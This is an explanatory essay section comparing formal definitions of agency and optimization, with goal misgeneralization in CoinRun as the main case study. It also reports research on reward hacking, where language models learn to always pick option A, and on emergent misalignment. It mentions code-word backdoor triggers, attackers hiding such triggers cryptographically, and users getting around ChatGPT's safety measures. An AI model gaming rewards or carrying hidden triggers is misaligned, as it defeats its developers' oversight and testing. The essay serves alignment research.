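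Later researchers have taken up the dynamical approach. LessWrong's *Dynamical systems*, an index of forum posts, lists Flint's essay together with *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* by Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, and *A dynamical systems primer for entropy and optimization* by Alex Altair. Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, acknowledges in *Defining optimization* that there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. The group accepts simple attractors as optimizers but finds them boring, and considers agents more interesting. It also notes that optimization can only be temporary in an ergodic system, whose path eventually spreads out over all its possible states, which supports Flint's suggestion of a time limit.

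Kosoy proposes that agency is optimization plus learning. A ball reaches the bottom of one valley because of that valley's shape, whereas an agent can steer towards its goal in a class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Her account therefore requires an observer to vary the world around a system as well as the system's starting state. The square-root program recovers from many changes to its estimate, but it cannot learn that its user now wants the square root of three.

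## An agent trained to reach a coin, and tests that change its environment

Changing a system's environment can reveal a goal that nobody had noticed. Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. It earned a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin, which lay at the far right of every training level, next to a wall.

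The network learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin at random reachable places in new levels. The network still avoided the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin.

The share of levels in which such a network gets the coin can be misleading, because a player running to the end often touches the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its network got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small lead may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues similarly compared their network with a player that can't see the coin. The network missed the coin somewhat less often than this player would, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

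When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the network became much more likely to go for it, and randomizing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the network to pursue coins anywhere. A network that had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze needed more varied training. It kept using the corner as a guide until the region where cheese could appear was quite large.

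Rare exceptions may also have too little effect on training. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, a network that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1% of its average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore proposes minimizing regret, the shortfall from the best possible result, in the level where it is largest. The network's regret in the exceptional level is large however rare that level is. The paper reports promising results, but current versions of the method don't prevent the failure in all cases.

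### Which goal did the network learn?

In the training levels, "it wants the coin" and "it wants the end of the level" predicted the same moves. An observer using Bayes's rule would have ended with the same odds between them as at the start, however many moves they saw. MEG would have given the two goals equal scores for the same reason. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, and proves that training under it risks producing an agent that, in new situations, stays capable but pursues a different goal.

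Pushing the character back to the left would not have shown which goal the agent had, because the character would have returned to the same place under either one. An observer who relies on perturbations therefore has to move the coin as well as the character.

Moving the coin didn't show whether the network was heading for the wall at the end or just moving right. To test this, the researchers let the character pass through the wall.

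| Supposed goal | Training levels | Coin moved | Wall made passable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | goes to the right-hand end | goes to the coin | goes to the coin |
| The end wall | goes to the right-hand end | goes to the right-hand end | stops at the wall |
| Moving right | goes to the right-hand end | goes to the right-hand end | passes through the wall |

The character went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

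The network had two outputs, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was highest when the character was just to the left of the wall, and it did not change significantly when a coin was visible. An engineer who took these estimates as a guide to the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze, which left unclear whether the goal was a colour or a shape. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, the network earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless. The language model in *A Behavioural and Representational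 Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also tended to collect useless keys.

### Defining a wrongly learned goal

A network can also fail in a new environment because it no longer does anything sensible. Langosco and colleagues use the agent-device test to separate this from pursuing the wrong goal. By their definition, a policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and

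p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

on average over the paths τ that it takes there, where the two sides are the probabilities that the agent mixture and the device mixture give to a path. The first condition means that the system fails at the intended task, and the second that it still seems to be pursuing something. Bayes's rule then indicates which goals are the most probable.

They checked the definition in a grid of 20 by 20 squares, using paths generated by fixed rules. The supposed agent could have any accessible square as its goal. The scores are negative log likelihoods, so lower is better.

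| Path | Agent | Device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goes to the goal after it has moved | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classified all four paths as the researchers expected, but they calculated the mixtures only for this grid. They acknowledge that choosing a good prior over goals is hard and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

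CoinRun may not be an example of a wrongly learned goal. The short rule "run right and jump over whatever is in the way" mentions no goal, and it predicts that the character will pass through the wall. An observer who gave this rule enough prior weight would classify the network as a device, which by the definition has no wrongly learned goal. The maze is a better example, because a network that reaches the upper right corner of many different mazes has to turn away from that corner repeatedly on the way.

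### Option A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a close counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They turned mathematics problems into questions with four options and trained small open models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 of them. The correct answer was always option A, so only correct answers were rewarded, but a model could get the reward by always choosing A without solving the problem. They tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

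Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from Alibaba, chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% of the answers right, roughly the rate expected from guessing. A copy trained on shuffled options got about 67% right. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% accuracy to 31%. Larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, so the ambiguity in the reward did not determine what a model would learn.

Some of the models that chose A could still do at least some of the mathematics. A second language model, used as a judge, found that in 66% of cases Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong option although its written reasoning supported the correct answer. A stricter check, which only compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct one, put the figure at 19%. The gap between the two figures makes it hard to know how much of the ability survived.

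Mishra and colleagues also asked a single question with one harmful and one honest option, 50 times in each order. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. If the harmful option had always been A, an observer could easily have concluded that training had made the model prefer harmful options.

Mishra and colleagues treat these results as goal misgeneralization, but "always choose A" is a very clear example of a device. The models certainly learned something other than what the researchers wanted, though they may not have learned to pursue anything.

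Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, suggest how training might select among behaviours that a model already has. They first taught Google's Gemma 3 1B to answer about half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answered questions correctly when they were labelled A and refused the same questions when they were labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. Rewarding correct answers to questions labelled A then made the model behave like Alice, with accuracy rising from 40% to 63% on those questions and falling from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B.

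Their mathematical version treats the model as a mixture in which policy *i* has weight wᵢ, and lets training change only the weights. The weights of policies that earn less than the best reward then shrink towards zero. If two policies tie for the best reward, the larger initial weight grows faster. If the same holds in CoinRun, a slight initial bias towards running right could win out over a tendency to seek coins, although the reward favours neither. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built the conflict into their model, so we can't tell from their experiment how often ordinary training produces one.

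*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mentions emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a language model behave badly on many others. As in the CoinRun failure, the new behaviour extends far beyond the training examples. Unlike in CoinRun, where every reward was correct, the training data is often bad in itself.

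### What would the mouse do if the ice changed?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. For example, a firm that knew its customers had become more sensitive to price would charge a different price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that the agent-device test might count the rock as an agent, because the test considers only what a system actually does.

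Their main example is a mouse that starts on the middle square of a row of three. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. An ordinary causal diagram has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

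Kenton and colleagues give each of these three variables a "mechanism variable" that specifies how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for position is the slipperiness of the ice, *p*, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is *q*. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter can change *p* and *q* and see whether the decision rule changes too. The mouse must be able to learn of each change, so the experimenter keeps the change in place over many trials and observes the mouse once it has finished learning.

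If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), since it may also slip to the left and find the cheese there.

| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

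The discovery procedure varies one variable while holding everything else fixed, and draws an arrow from it to any other variable that responds. Changing either *p* or *q* alone changes what the mouse does, so the procedure draws an arrow from each to the mouse's decision rule.

The mouse might care about its position or about the cheese. To find out which, the experimenter makes the cheese equally likely to turn up wherever the mouse is. The mouse then stops responding to *p*, so its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. The cheese has no further effects in the diagram for the experimenter to remove, so the response to *q* remains. Finally, the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse's choice doesn't affect where it ends up. If the mouse now stops responding to *q* as well, it had been adapting because of what its choice would bring about. The procedure then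 labels the choice a decision and the cheese the mouse's goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that agents choose the best available policy after every change, which a mediocre chess player doesn't do. Another is that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects. This second assumption is close to the definition of an agent, so the theorem gives little independent reason to think that everything the procedure finds is an agent.

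The result depends on which variables the analyst chooses. If the diagram leaves out the cheese, the procedure will label the mouse's position as its goal. Anyone who described CoinRun only by the character's position could make the same mistake about the training process. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the frame, and suggest choosing variables that somebody knows how to measure and change.

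The answer is also either yes or no, because the procedure draws an arrow if the mouse's behavior changes at all. A mouse that goes right 80% of the time and drops to 79% when the cheese moves gets the same arrow as one that follows the cheese every time, although MEG would give them very different scores.

### Thermostats and finished networks

If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat doesn't adapt, just as Levine's didn't when wired to an air conditioner. By this definition, the thermostat is therefore not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most networks trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process adapts when the effects of actions change, but the finished network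 usually isn't an agent because its policy is fixed.

In CoinRun, moving the coin in some of the training levels produces a network that goes for the coin, so the causal test would identify the coin as the goal of the training process, as the researchers intended. The finished network trained on the unchanged levels runs to the right instead, but if its policy is fixed, the test attributes no goal to it. An engineer who relied on the test would therefore not find out that the network fails because it learned to run right rather than go for the coin.

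However, an agent can change its behaviour even when its weights are fixed. A language model, for example, may change its plan when a user mentions that the heater now cools the room. Whether such a model passes the test depends on whether the experimenter lets it learn about the change.

The test can still correct a safety analysis. Some researchers had proposed training a recommender system on the clicks predicted by a model of its user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually train such a model on past users' data. If recommendations affected people differently, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the system's policy. By their definition, the system could therefore be influencing users' opinions in a goal-directed way.

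### Looking for search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because the person who designed it did all the searching. A chess program that compares the positions its moves would lead to does qualify, but AlphaGo's policy network, used without search, probably doesn't, however well it plays.

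Training searches for good weights, and Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. If it produces a network that also searches, they call that network a mesa-optimizer and the objective it uses its mesa-objective. They distinguish this from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from what the system does. Even a brick has at least Shah's matching function as a behavioural objective, but a system must be an optimizer to have a mesa-objective.

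"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes a network that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors, it might go to the doors or to red objects. A researcher who found the objective inside the network could predict which, without building the new maze. The CoinRun experiments provide no evidence of such an internal objective. Langosco and colleagues stress that a network can pursue the wrong goal without doing any internal search, and that their experiments don't demonstrate a mesa-optimizer.

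The definition avoids the triviality problem because a matching function that exists only in the observer's notes is not represented within the system. But Hubinger and colleagues give no test for whether a network represents an objective explicitly. They also assume that search is enough to make a system pursue something coherent, though they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

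### A model of the world in the policy

Behaviour alone can sometimes establish that a system contains certain information. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone with the policy of a sufficiently capable agent can calculate from it how the agent's environment works.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent can get from any state to any other and always has at least two possible actions, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes don't change over time. The agent receives a goal as an input and follows a deterministic policy. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

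Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The policy then determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, this gives the following limits.

| Longest sequence of subgoals, *n* | Error if δ = 0 | Error if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

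An agent that succeeds only half as often as possible must still have an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences. The exception is rare events, which may be the ones a safety engineer cares about most. If an event's probability P is 0.001, the limit on the model's error for *n* = 101 and δ = 0 is about 0.0045, more than four times P, so the agent need not know whether the event can happen at all.

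In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose we want to know how often a robot's steps on ice succeed. We could let the robot choose, by its first action, between the goals "at most 60 of the next 100 steps succeed" and "more than 60 succeed", then repeat this with other numbers in place of 60. If three in four steps succeed, a perfect agent will switch from the second kind of goal to the first when that number reaches about 75.

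Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it has to reach on the next step, nobody can use its policy to narrow down the probabilities at all.

They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the method would be accurate. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings or act randomly, and to less general agents.

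Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't imply that an agent uses its model to plan. A giant table listing the right action for every goal and history would also meet the theorem's conditions, so we can't use the theorem to tell Hubinger's optimizers from Block's machine.

A variant of the theorem recovers the agent's own model of the world, even if that model is wrong. It assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to that model. If the delivery drone with the bad map met this condition, an engineer could give it many different destinations and recover the map from its choices. The method requires the engineer to set the agent's goals, so it can't be used on the CoinRun network, which takes no goal as an input.

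## The same systems judged by each definition

Eight systems are enough to show where the definitions disagree. Seven are familiar: the ball in the valley, the thermostat, a robot that turns whenever it meets a wall, AlphaGo's policy network playing without search, a tree, a program that minimizes a function in one step, and a mouse searching for cheese in a maze that has none. The eighth is a delivery robot that takes parcels to the door, but takes them to the river when it hears a certain code word, which happens about once in 10,000 trips.

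| System | Agent-device test | MEG | Flint's definition | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | device | maximum if its direction counts as a choice, otherwise zero | yes, weakly† | no |
| Thermostat | borderline† | high for a room near 20 degrees | yes, with heater and room | no alone, yes with its designers† |
| Wall-following robot | device† | low for avoiding collisions | yes, with the edge of the room as target | no |
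| Go network without search | agent† | high for winning | yes, against opponents it usually beats | no alone, yes with its training |
| Tree | no verdict until someone defines its inputs and outputs | positive for reaching light | yes† | no alone, yes with its evolution |
| One-step solver | borderline | maximum for the right answer | yes, like almost any program | no |
| Mouse in an empty maze | device, or an agent that errs a lot | zero | no | yes |
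| Robot with a code word | agent | almost maximum for reaching the door | yes, except after the code word | no, if its program is fixed |

A dagger marks a verdict from the people who proposed the definition. The other entries come from applying the definition to the system, and someone who applied it differently could dispute several of them.

Of the marked verdicts, only the one on the wall-following robot rests on a calculation, which Orseau and colleagues made. The other marked verdicts are informal judgements. Two unmarked entries match remarks about similar cases, one by Orseau and colleagues about a falling stone and the other by Kenton and colleagues about policies that stay fixed after training.

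### Why the verdicts differ

The definitions disagree about the ball because they use different criteria. Flint's definition depends only on where the ball goes. The agent-device test compares how well descriptions with and without a goal predict the ball, and Newton's laws, which involve no goal, predict it better. MEG compares predictions based on the goal with random guessing, and the goal can do better than guessing even for a ball. Other definitions also admit the ball. According to *Defining optimization*, most attempts at a definition would count any path that starts in a basin of attraction as optimizing.

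In an empty square room of 20 by 20 cells, the wall-following robot drives straight until it meets a wall, turns, and then circles the room along its edge. If someone carries it to the middle, it goes back to the edge. The 76 edge cells are therefore a target set whose basin is all 400 cells. Yet according to Orseau and colleagues, an observer is tempted to say that the robot wants to avoid walls.

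MEG gives that goal a small positive score. Suppose the robot loses a point for bumping into a wall, and we judge each move separately. When the robot faces a wall, one of its four options is bad and the other three are equally good, so the goal predicts its actual turn with probability 1/3. The score is ln(1/3) − ln(1/4) = 0.29, out of a possible ln 4 = 1.39. The robot's turning rule explains why it always turns the same way, but the goal of avoiding collisions doesn't.

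The two definitions differ in which changes a system must withstand. Under Flint's definition, it must recover from disturbances to its state, and both the thermostat and the tree can do this, for example after someone briefly opens a window or breaks off a branch. Under the causal test, it must adapt when its actions have different effects. A thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater would keep making a cold room colder. If growing towards the light made a tree lose energy, a single tree would probably keep growing towards it, although natural selection might eventually produce trees that didn't. Levine combines the two views by saying that the thermostat pursues its temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same.

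The causal test also looks for a particular part of the system, while *The ground of optimization* treats the optimizer and what it acts on as one system. Kenton and colleagues object that this leaves open which part is the agent. They doubt that the ease of redirecting a system can identify the agent, because intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome. For example, turning down the thermostat's dial and holding a candle under its sensor both make the room colder.

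The causal test can detect the goal of the mouse in the empty maze, because an experimenter can put cheese in one corner, let the mouse learn about it and see its route change. MEG gives zero because nothing the mouse does in the maze as it stands can get it any cheese. Neither test detects the goal of someone trying to invent a perpetual motion machine. The causal test fails here because no experimenter can make such a machine possible and see whether the inventor adapts.

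Kenton and colleagues also object that the agent-device test can't detect agents with very few options. Suppose a mouse makes one choice between two sides, and cheese is the only goal under consideration. The test's agent mixture and device mixture both give the mouse's choice a probability of 1/2, so the test stays at even odds, however hungry the mouse is. The causal test can still give a result if the experimenter moves the cheese and waits for the mouse to learn.

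The definitions judge the robot with the code word almost the same as one that always goes to the door. If each trip is a choice between the door and the river, its MEG for reaching the door is 0.692, compared with 0.693 for a perfectly reliable robot. Someone who watched 1,000 trips would have about a 90% chance of never hearing the code word. Under Flint's definition, the states in which the robot has just heard the code word lie outside the basin of attraction, but an observer who only pushed the robot off course would not find them.

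### What each definition leaves open

Some of these verdicts would change if the observer made different choices, and each definition requires different ones.

| Definition | What the observer chooses |
|---|---|
| Agent-device test | the possible goals and devices, and a prior for each |
| MEG | which variable might be a decision, its list of options, and the variables that utility may depend on |
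| Causal test | the variables, and which of them are mechanisms |
| Biehl and Virgo's interpretations | the decision problem, and the map from internal states to beliefs |
| Flint's definition | the configuration space, the target set, and a way to compare their sizes |

All of them also need someone to draw the system's boundary.

The one-step solver shows how much the variables matter to MEG. For any number *c* from 0 to 255, the right answer is *c*. If all inputs are equally likely and the utility is 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, the solver gets the maximum score, ln 256 = 5.55. The program that always writes 7 gets zero, because it is right for one input in 256, as often as a random guess. If the utility is instead 1 for the number 7 and 0 otherwise, the solver gets zero and the other program gets ln 256.

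An observer who lets utility depend on the answer but not on the problem will therefore find a goal only in the program that ignores the problem. Similarly, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* points out that the goal-directedness of agents that follow instructions can be fully measured only if utility can depend on the instruction.

MEG also depends on how the observer lists the options. A mouse that always goes to the cheese, which is on the left or the right equally often, has a MEG of 0.69. If the observer lists "walk right" and "hop right" as separate options, the score rises to 0.75, although the mouse never hops. The score rises because random guessing is now a weaker baseline, since it picks "left" only one time in three.

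The causal test is hard to apply because its result depends on which variables the analyst calls mechanisms, a term that *Measuring Goal-Directedness* argues Kenton and colleagues never define. The procedure finds an agent if the analyst draws the mouse and its cheese with mechanism variables, but not if the analyst draws essentially the same model as an ordinary causal diagram. Kenton and colleagues' rule of keeping a change to a mechanism in place over many trials gives an experimenter some guidance, but a change that lasts long enough for a quick learner to adapt may be too brief for a slow one.

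The level of detail can even affect how many agents there are. In one common kind of reinforcement learning, an "actor" picks the action that a "critic" rates most highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward for each action. Kenton and colleagues show that a detailed diagram of this system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser diagram contains one agent, which tries to influence the reward. They consider both diagrams accurate, but they reject a third in which the critic is the only agent, because it implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

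### Four properties of an agent

Abel and colleagues divide Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's account of agency into four properties. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of them. They argue that nobody can establish any of these properties without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't dictate.

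The boundary between a system and its surroundings can be drawn in more than one place. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick that a person is holding may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. For a learning program that uses a neural network, the boundary can enclose the whole network or only its last few layers. The optimal policy can depend on where the boundary is drawn.

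The source of an action seems clear in some cases. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall. Abel and colleagues use the causal test to make this distinction precise, and the test's result depends on which variables are in the diagram.

The triviality problem is that any system's behavior fits some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. To exclude meaningless goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for useful explanations.

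A policy that always gives the same output for the same input adapts whenever its input changes if any change in output counts as adapting, but it never adapts if adapting means changing the policy itself. Abel and colleagues cite Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

Since an agent must have all four properties, they conclude that agency is relative to a frame that settles all four choices. But four properties can each depend on the frame without their combination doing so. Suppose a stone has a goal in some frames and is the source of its own motion in others, but never both in the same frame. It would then not be an agent in any frame. To show that agency itself varies, they need a system that has all four properties in one frame and lacks at least one in another. The thermostat is a plausible example. The argument gives much less reason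 to think that a person's agency, or a stone's lack of it, would change between sensible frames.

### Does relative mean arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice of frame arbitrary. They are right if this means only that the definition of agency doesn't determine the frame, but there may still be reasons to prefer one frame to another.

There is often an obvious reason to choose one frame over another. It makes sense to count the stick as part of the person when measuring how far they can reach, but not when measuring how firmly they are gripping it. Kenton and colleagues also give rules for choosing variables that exclude many frames before any test begins. For example, someone must know how to measure and change each variable, and the value of one variable must never logically rule out a value of another. Once the frame includes the thermostat's dial, turning the dial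 down to 18 degrees distinguishes a working thermostat from the broken one, because only the working one responds.

Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a principle for choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power, though they say it is unclear which principles are defensible. If this principle is defensible, the choice of frame isn't arbitrary in the stronger sense.

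The usefulness of a frame depends on what someone wants to know, so choosing a frame becomes a matter of choosing a purpose. This is often harmless. For example, two engineers who both want to stop a robot from driving into a river will usually choose similar boundaries and variables.

The prior over goals is harder to justify in this way. An engineer needs a prior exactly when the record fits several goals that imply different behaviour in new situations. The engineer wants an accurate prediction, but that aim doesn't determine which prior will give one. The prior therefore comes closer to being arbitrary than any other choice in a frame.

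### What a change of coordinates can alter

Dynamical definitions avoid part of the problem, because whether a system has an attractor doesn't depend on the scale on which an observer records its states. Suppose a wagon rolls along a level track and friction halves its speed every second. If *v* is its speed as a fraction of its top speed, then rest (*v* = 0) is an attractor, and its basin includes every speed from 0 to 1.

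Another observer records the wagon's kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of its speed. As a fraction of its maximum, the energy is *e* = *v*², and it falls to a quarter of its value every second. Rest is now the state *e* = 0, which is still an attractor with every state in its basin.

The same holds for any change of coordinates that is continuous in both directions and gives each state its own label. If the wagon's states approach rest on one scale, continuity ensures that they also do so on the other, and the same argument works in reverse. Such a change therefore cannot create or destroy an attractor or move a state from one basin to another. However, the new scale must include every state. A logarithmic scale has no point for rest, and on it the wagon's speed drops by the same amount every second forever.

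The relative size of the target set is different. Suppose the target is "nearly at rest", meaning at most a tenth of top speed.

| Quantity recorded | Change each second | Target | Share of the basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, v | halves | 0 to 0.1 | 10% |
| Energy, v² | falls to a quarter | 0 to 0.01 | 1% |
| Square root of speed, √v | falls to 71% | 0 to 0.32 | 32% |

An observer can give the target any share of the basin between 0 and 100% by raising *v* to a suitable power. Some choices would be unusual, such as the square root of speed, but physicists routinely use both speed and energy, and neither is the more correct scale. Flint's requirement that the target be much smaller than the basin therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale.

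Merging or dropping variables can do more damage because it isn't reversible. A full description of the wagon includes its position and speed. The states with zero speed together form an attractor, since the wagon comes to rest from any start, although not always in the same place. An observer who records only position sees the wagon stop at different points on the track, none of which attracts it. In that description, the resting states cover the whole track, so they make only a trivial target. Merging states can also hide a difference between attractors. If a valley has two hollows at equal distances from a central ridge, the two attractors look like one to an observer who records only the ball's distance from the ridge.

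Size can be measured by probability, which doesn't depend on the scale. If disturbances leave the wagon at every speed equally often, they leave it in the target 10% of the time, whether an observer records speed or energy, because relabelling the states doesn't change how often they occur. But somebody has to decide how likely each disturbance is, which is much like choosing a prior.

### Which differences are substantive

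Predictive and dynamical definitions therefore differ partly just in which choices they state openly. Both need someone to name a candidate outcome, as a utility function or a target set, and to choose a way of counting the alternatives. The agent-device test counts them with priors and MEG with a uniform guess over the listed options, and both put the numbers into their formulas. Flint's definition uses the word "small" instead of a number. But it does make the boundary explicit by requiring an observer to say what the whole system includes, whereas the agent-device test starts from a boundary someone has already drawn.

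The definitions also currently differ in the situations they cover. The predictive tests apply to a system in the situations it actually meets, while Flint's definition also covers disturbances that may never occur, and the causal test covers changes in how the world works. This difference could disappear, because an observer could calculate MEG over all of these situations. For example, the mouse would no longer score zero if some of the mazes contained cheese.

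The last difference would remain even if two observers made all the same choices. Suppose both study the thermostat together with its heater and room, record the same temperatures, include the same open windows and name the same target. The room returns to 20 degrees after each disturbance, which is enough for a dynamical definition. The agent-device test stays close to even odds, because the rule "heat when the temperature is below 20" predicts the readings about as well as the goal does. The observers agree about everything the thermostat does and would do, so further measurement of the room cannot settle their disagreement, which is about whether an equally good explanation without a goal counts against the thermostat having one.

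## What each kind of definition can guarantee about an AI system

An engineer can make the heating safe without resolving that disagreement about the thermostat, because safety depends on whether the room can ever become dangerously hot. A guarantee is a claim about every situation in a stated set, and it holds as long as the stated assumptions do. An example is "If the sensor is accurate to within a degree and the switch works, the heater will never take the room above 25 degrees." The fact that the heater has never overheated a room may be evidence for a guarantee, but it isn't one itself.

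People want at least three guarantees about an AI system: that it will stay within a set of safe states, that it pursues the goal its developers intended, and that it pursues no goal at all. None of these implies another. The delivery drone with the bad map is pursuing the intended goal when it sets a pizza down in traffic. A loose roof tile has no goal but can kill someone, and a robot behind a locked door may stay within the safe states while pursuing a terrible goal.

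*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists three components required to guarantee that an AI system stays safe. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The paper compares AI to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

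### Forecasts from a perfect record

Predictive definitions turn past behaviour into a forecast. Suppose an observer has settled on a goal and has watched a system take the best action for it 100 times in a row. The agent-device test treats every error rate ε between 0 and 1 as equally likely in advance. Under that assumption, the probability of *n* best actions in a row is

∫ (1 − ε)ⁿ dε = 1/(n + 1), with ε running from 0 to 1.

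To find the chance that *m* more best actions will follow, we divide the probability of a run of n + m by the probability of a run of *n*:

P(next m all best) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 100 perfect steps, the next step has a 1/102 chance of not being the best one. The chance that the next 1,000 steps are all best is only 101/1101, or about 9%.

| Perfect steps observed | Chance that the next step is not the best | Chance that the next 1,000 are all best |
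|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 99% |

To be 99% confident of a perfect run, this observer needs a perfect record about 99 times as long.

The prior makes a large difference. Another observer might give a probability of one half to the hypothesis that the system never errs, and spread the other half evenly over all the error rates. After the same 100 steps, this observer puts the chance of 1,000 more perfect steps at 99.1%, rather than 9%. The difference comes entirely from the probability each observer initially gave to that hypothesis.

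Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver to intervene. They say its failure rate is then probably less than one in a million miles. The test supports this only weakly, since a car that fails once in a million miles on average has about a 37% chance of passing. Reducing that chance to 5% takes a test of about three million miles.

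### When the situations change

All these figures apply only if new situations are of the same kind as the old ones. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to the cars, and a million safe miles among cautious drivers would then be a poor guide to future safety. The CoinRun network also had an excellent record while the coin was in its usual place, but its performance dropped when the coin was moved.

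Opponents can change the situations on purpose. If people say the code word only by accident, the delivery robot rarely goes to the river, but someone who learns the word can send it there every time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that an attacker can use cryptography to hide such a trigger in a model, making it very hard to find for anyone who doesn't already know it. Even without sabotage, testing can miss a lot. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

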